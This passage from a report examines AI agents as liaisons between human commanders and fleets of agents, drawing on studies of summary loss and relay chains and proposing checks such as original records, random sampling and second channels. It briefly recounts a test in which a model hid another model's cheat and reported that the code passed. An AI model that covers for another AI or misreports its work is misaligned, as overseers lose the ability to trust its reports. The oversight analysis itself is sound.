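Information can also go the other way. Moore imagines a manager who oversees several oil rigs through one top-level agent:

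1. Agents on each rig control the equipment second by second and send reports up.
2. The top-level agent combines the reports and drops what the manager doesn't need.
3. It sends a short message, for example that a rig slowed its drilling because of vibration, that an agent changed the weight on the drill bit by 5%, and that this worked.
4. If the manager asks for more, it supplies its reasoning or a chart.

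One person can then supervise an agent that supervises fifty others, but that person can ask for details only about events the agent chose to report. The agent also judges for itself whether the change worked. In the convoy's case, the agent might report that five roads are clear and one has a truck on it, when cloud has hidden one of the five for ten minutes. The agent has to distinguish roads it has confirmed are clear from roads it cannot see.

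Both designs are proposals by one independent researcher with a background in energy operations. Moore didn't test either against a human liaison.

### An agent that runs the work and calls on people

In the third design, the agent plans the work and involves people only when it needs knowledge, action or authorisation that only they can provide. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way. AI models already use software tools by reading a description of each one and calling it when needed. Tang and colleagues also gave the model a description of a person.

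1. **Define the person.** Before the task, the person fills in a questionnaire about their abilities, the information they hold and what they may authorise.
2. **Decide when to ask.** The agent divides the task into parts and asks for help when a part needs human judgement, private information or permission.
3. **Ask.** The agent explains the goal, puts a specific question, clears up any misunderstanding and confirms the result.

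This agent is mainly a coordinator, but it acts as a liaison whenever it asks a question. With the six drones, it would assign the roads itself and call the commander only for decisions such as whether to watch a road or photograph the river bank.

The researchers tested the system with 32 people. Half planned trips within a budget and other limits, and half wrote story outlines. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary chat assistant that they had to direct themselves. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well out of date.

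| Measure | Human Tool | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of trip plans | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Story score, given by an AI model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Story comparisons won, judged by 20 people | 61% | 37% |
| Mental effort in story writing | 70.6 | 87.9 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Mental effort also fell in trip planning, but that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Tang and colleagues say they report only significant results, so readers can't tell how many other measures showed no benefit.

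It's also unclear how much the questions contributed. Human Tool broke the task into steps and coached people through them, and participants gave this guidance much of the credit. A system that planned just as well without calling on anyone might have improved results nearly as much. The study also had no group that worked with a human liaison.

Some participants felt "carried along" by the guidance. This may matter little to someone planning a holiday, but an overseer who only answers the agent's questions may never learn what it decided without asking.

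### A voice agent in place of a human expert

*Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) compared an automated go-between with a human one. Twelve people at a university directed a robot arm to place an object in a box by giving instructions to either a remote expert, who had driven robots for more than 200 hours, or a voice agent. Everyone used both in three tasks: protecting a fragile object from a heavy one, packing objects tightly or loosely, and grouping related objects.

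In each task, the robot first placed the object without knowing the person's preference. The person then corrected the placement through the expert or the voice agent. Finally, the researchers moved the other objects, and the robot applied the stored correction to the new layout.

People could talk to the expert for as long as they liked while the expert moved the arm. The voice agent accepted one spoken instruction in a form listed on a card, such as "Group it with Object 2". It matched keywords to a position and didn't use a language model.

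Kotapati and colleagues scored each placement from 0 to 1. In a study this small, finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the expert and the voice agent were equally good, so the researchers used an equivalence test. The test is passed only if the data make an average difference of 0.10 or more unlikely in either direction.

At the correction stage, the voice agent passed the equivalence test for compactness and grouping but not for protection. The researchers had chosen the test's margin from trial runs and expert judgement. Failing the test doesn't show that the voice agent was worse at protection. With 12 people, the test fails even when the average difference between the two scores is zero, if that difference varies from person to person with a standard deviation above about 0.19.

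After the researchers moved the objects, the grouping scores fell significantly with the voice agent but not with the expert. Kotapati and colleagues attribute the fall to the system storing each preference as a direction and a distance. If the record is "5 cm to the right of Object 2", and an unrelated object now stands 10 cm to the right of Object 2, the robot will put the new object halfway between them, and the grouping is lost. But the system stored the expert's corrections in the same form, so this can't be the whole explanation. A significant fall with one and not the other also doesn't prove that the two differed.

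Eight of the 12 found the expert and the voice agent equally easy to use. Five thought the expert was more reliable, three thought the voice agent was, and four saw no difference, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The tasks probably favoured the voice agent. The objects differed only in their colours and markers, and the researchers had told people which were fragile and which belonged together. Someone packing their grandmother's china may want something that the words on the card can't express. A language model might cope with that, but this study doesn't show whether it would. The study also tested only one expert.

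### What language models lose when they pass text on

A language model could accept much vaguer instructions than the voice agent did, but it can also change what it passes on. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text was a news story about a lorry driver fined after his load fell on a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it had become a story about a car receiving compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion.

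By the tenth round, chains that mixed several languages and models scored below 0.08 out of 1 for factual accuracy. Chains through French alone lost far less accuracy, and stricter instructions helped. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and are much weaker than current ones, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

Newer models copy messages well. In July 2026, Zeng passed messages containing 12 facts through six relays (*Faithful, Not Corrective*). DeepSeek's V4 Flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, and all of them when told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers exact. A much smaller model kept between 61% and 82%.

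Zeng also inserted a wrong name partway through the small model's chains. The wrong name reached the end of 83–100% of the chains, depending on the format. Nothing in the messages could have exposed the mistake, so a relay that copied accurately preserved it.

A liaison has to select and explain information as well as copy it, and selecting and explaining seem to introduce more errors. Zeng cites an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such a collapse happens only with a weak model or with stages that transform the content. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found that tentative claims had lost their qualifications by the end of a chain of 100 AI rewrites. When they asked for a version for a human reader, the number of surviving elements rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. Telling the last agent to "brief the commander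 properly" can't restore a doubt that an earlier agent dropped.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the most useful measurements on current models. Liu built 56 small games with hidden rules. In a chain of eight agents, each played one round and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. Liu compared the chain with a single agent that played all eight rounds and remembered everything.

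All six models learned less in a chain of agents than as a single agent. GPT-6 Astra lost 19% of the single agent's gains from experience, GPT-6.1-sol lost 26%, and GPT-5.6-luna, the worst, lost 48%. For most models, a chain of eight agents ended up about where a single agent had been after four rounds.

Liu then changed what the writer of the note could read. These are GPT-6.1-sol's results on the ten games where it had lost most.

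| What the next agent gets | What the note's writer has read | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The last note and one round | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of every round | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every round | No note | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent caused no loss as long as its successor had the record. Compressing the record to 300 characters caused some loss, and summarising earlier summaries caused much more.

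Most of the loss came from omission. Across all the games, later notes by the two strongest models stated about half of the rules correctly and about 5% wrongly, and left out the rest. An observation that made sense only alongside one from another round rarely got into the note, because the writer had no reason to think it mattered. Telling writers to list what was confirmed and what was still open didn't help, but lengthening the note to 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83.

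The games are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work. But a liaison agent that updates a running summary of six drones all morning is doing what caused the largest loss in the games.

### The case for and the case against

An AI liaison's main advantages are speed, volume and constant attention. It can read six drones' logs in the time a person takes to read one message. An operation can also run several copies so that requests don't queue, provided every copy has the latest context. It doesn't get tired during a night shift. When Zeng gave the stronger model an extra analysis task at every relay, the share of facts it kept changed by less than two percentage points.

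An AI liaison's attention is limited. In teamwork tests by Wu and colleagues, models with heavy workloads acted on unspoken needs less often than models with light workloads.

The main objection is that the overseer then depends on one machine for knowledge of the others. Suppose the drones' agents misidentify 5 vehicles in every 100. A liaison agent that misses one in ten of these mistakes lets through an average of 0.5 per 100 vehicles. If it runs on the same model as the drones' agents and tends to misread the same pictures, it might miss six in ten and let through 3. The overseer would get the same confident summary in both cases.

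These figures are invented, but Liu's results give some reason to expect shared weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1-sol tended to lose most on the same games (a rank correlation of 0.60), while their losses were unrelated to those of the four weaker models. However, these results concern learning and writing notes rather than checking reports, and the two models come from the same company.

An AI's report can also hide a problem the AI has seen. In the takeover tests described earlier, a model kept another model's cheat in the code and reported that the code passed all its tests. An overseer who read only that report would have had no reason to look further.

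Finally, a person who reads only summaries may gradually forget how the machines behave. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators who handled only exceptions still lost time working out what was going on. An overseer whose liaison agent fails would have to work out what was going on with all six drones at once.

### Original records, spot checks and a second channel

The first remedy is to keep the original records and give them to the AI that writes the summary. Liu's experiment is good evidence for this. On the games with the greatest losses, giving the AI these records recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1-sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6-terra. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1-sol recovered about 61%. A liaison agent should therefore write each report from the drones' logs rather than from its own last report.

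Another remedy is to add links so that a person can check the records, but none of these studies tested it. A link helps only if the commander has time to open it, and events that the summary left out have no link. Even complete information may not be enough, since *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that models sometimes had trouble using complete messages.

The second remedy is for people to check a random sample of reports. If 2% of reports are wrong, checking 50 gives a 64% chance of finding at least one bad report, and checking about 150 gives a 95% chance. If only one report in 200 is wrong, a 95% chance requires checking about 600. These figures assume that the checker recognises every error, which requires comparing each report with the video or log behind it.

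Sampling reports will also miss events that were never reported. To find those, the checker should pick random moments from the drones' video and find out whether the commander was told about anything important in them. Even then, sampling measures the liaison's overall error rate, and a report that leads to a strike may not be in the sample.

Reading the agents' messages is a poor substitute for checking the original sources. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) tested chains in which some of the agents saw a coordinated set of social media comments. Some models were four times as easily swayed as others, but the agents almost never repeated the claims in the comments. The study measured the effect by comparing each case with a matching one without the comments. An operation could likewise run its agents with and without a source it suspects and compare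 the results.

The third remedy is a second channel, which helps only if it fails independently of the first. Two AI summaries of one log have the same gaps as the log. A model from another company may make different mistakes, but these studies didn't measure how much that would help. A safer choice is a different source, such as a voice line to a drone's operator. The commander could also look at one drone's live picture at random times, which takes a minute or two.

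### What a human liaison still adds

People often assume that a human liaison has several advantages over an AI one. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Possible advantage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Knows facts that no machine has recorded | Good examples from the filter room and Duke's hospital, but no comparison with an AI that had the same access |
| Understands vague or unusual wishes | Weak. Kotapati and colleagues compared one expert with a keyword system |
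| Seems more reliable to the people involved | Five people against three, with four undecided |
| Gets facts out of reluctant people | Mixed |
| Makes different mistakes from the machines | Plausible, but untested here |
| Can answer for what they passed on | A matter of law and organisation, whatever the AI's accuracy |

The first advantage may shrink if the aid agencies let an AI liaison listen to the morning meeting, because it would then know about the late fuel delivery too. It would still miss what a driver mentions in the car park afterwards, and people may say less when they know software is listening.

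Evidence is mixed on whether AI liaisons can get reluctant people to share information. The best models rarely solved the crash puzzle when an upset teammate went quiet. But in the group discussion experiment, groups with a language model as facilitator shared more facts than groups with a human facilitator. The claim that "people open up to people" is therefore worth testing in one's own operation before using it as a reason to keep a human liaison.

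The most valuable advantage of a human liaison could be that a person makes different mistakes than an AI does, which is what the overseer needs from a second opinion. But this is true only while the person is looking at the machines' own output. A human liaison who reads the AI's summary and repeats it to the commander is passing on the same information through an extra step.

A person can answer for reports without writing all of them. The agent could draft the routine updates on the six roads, while a human liaison attends the meeting, checks a sample of the updates against the video and speaks to the commander about anything that could lead to a strike. The liaison needs enough time to check the updates and the authority to withdraw a report. Without both, they would be blamed for messages they had no real chance to correct.
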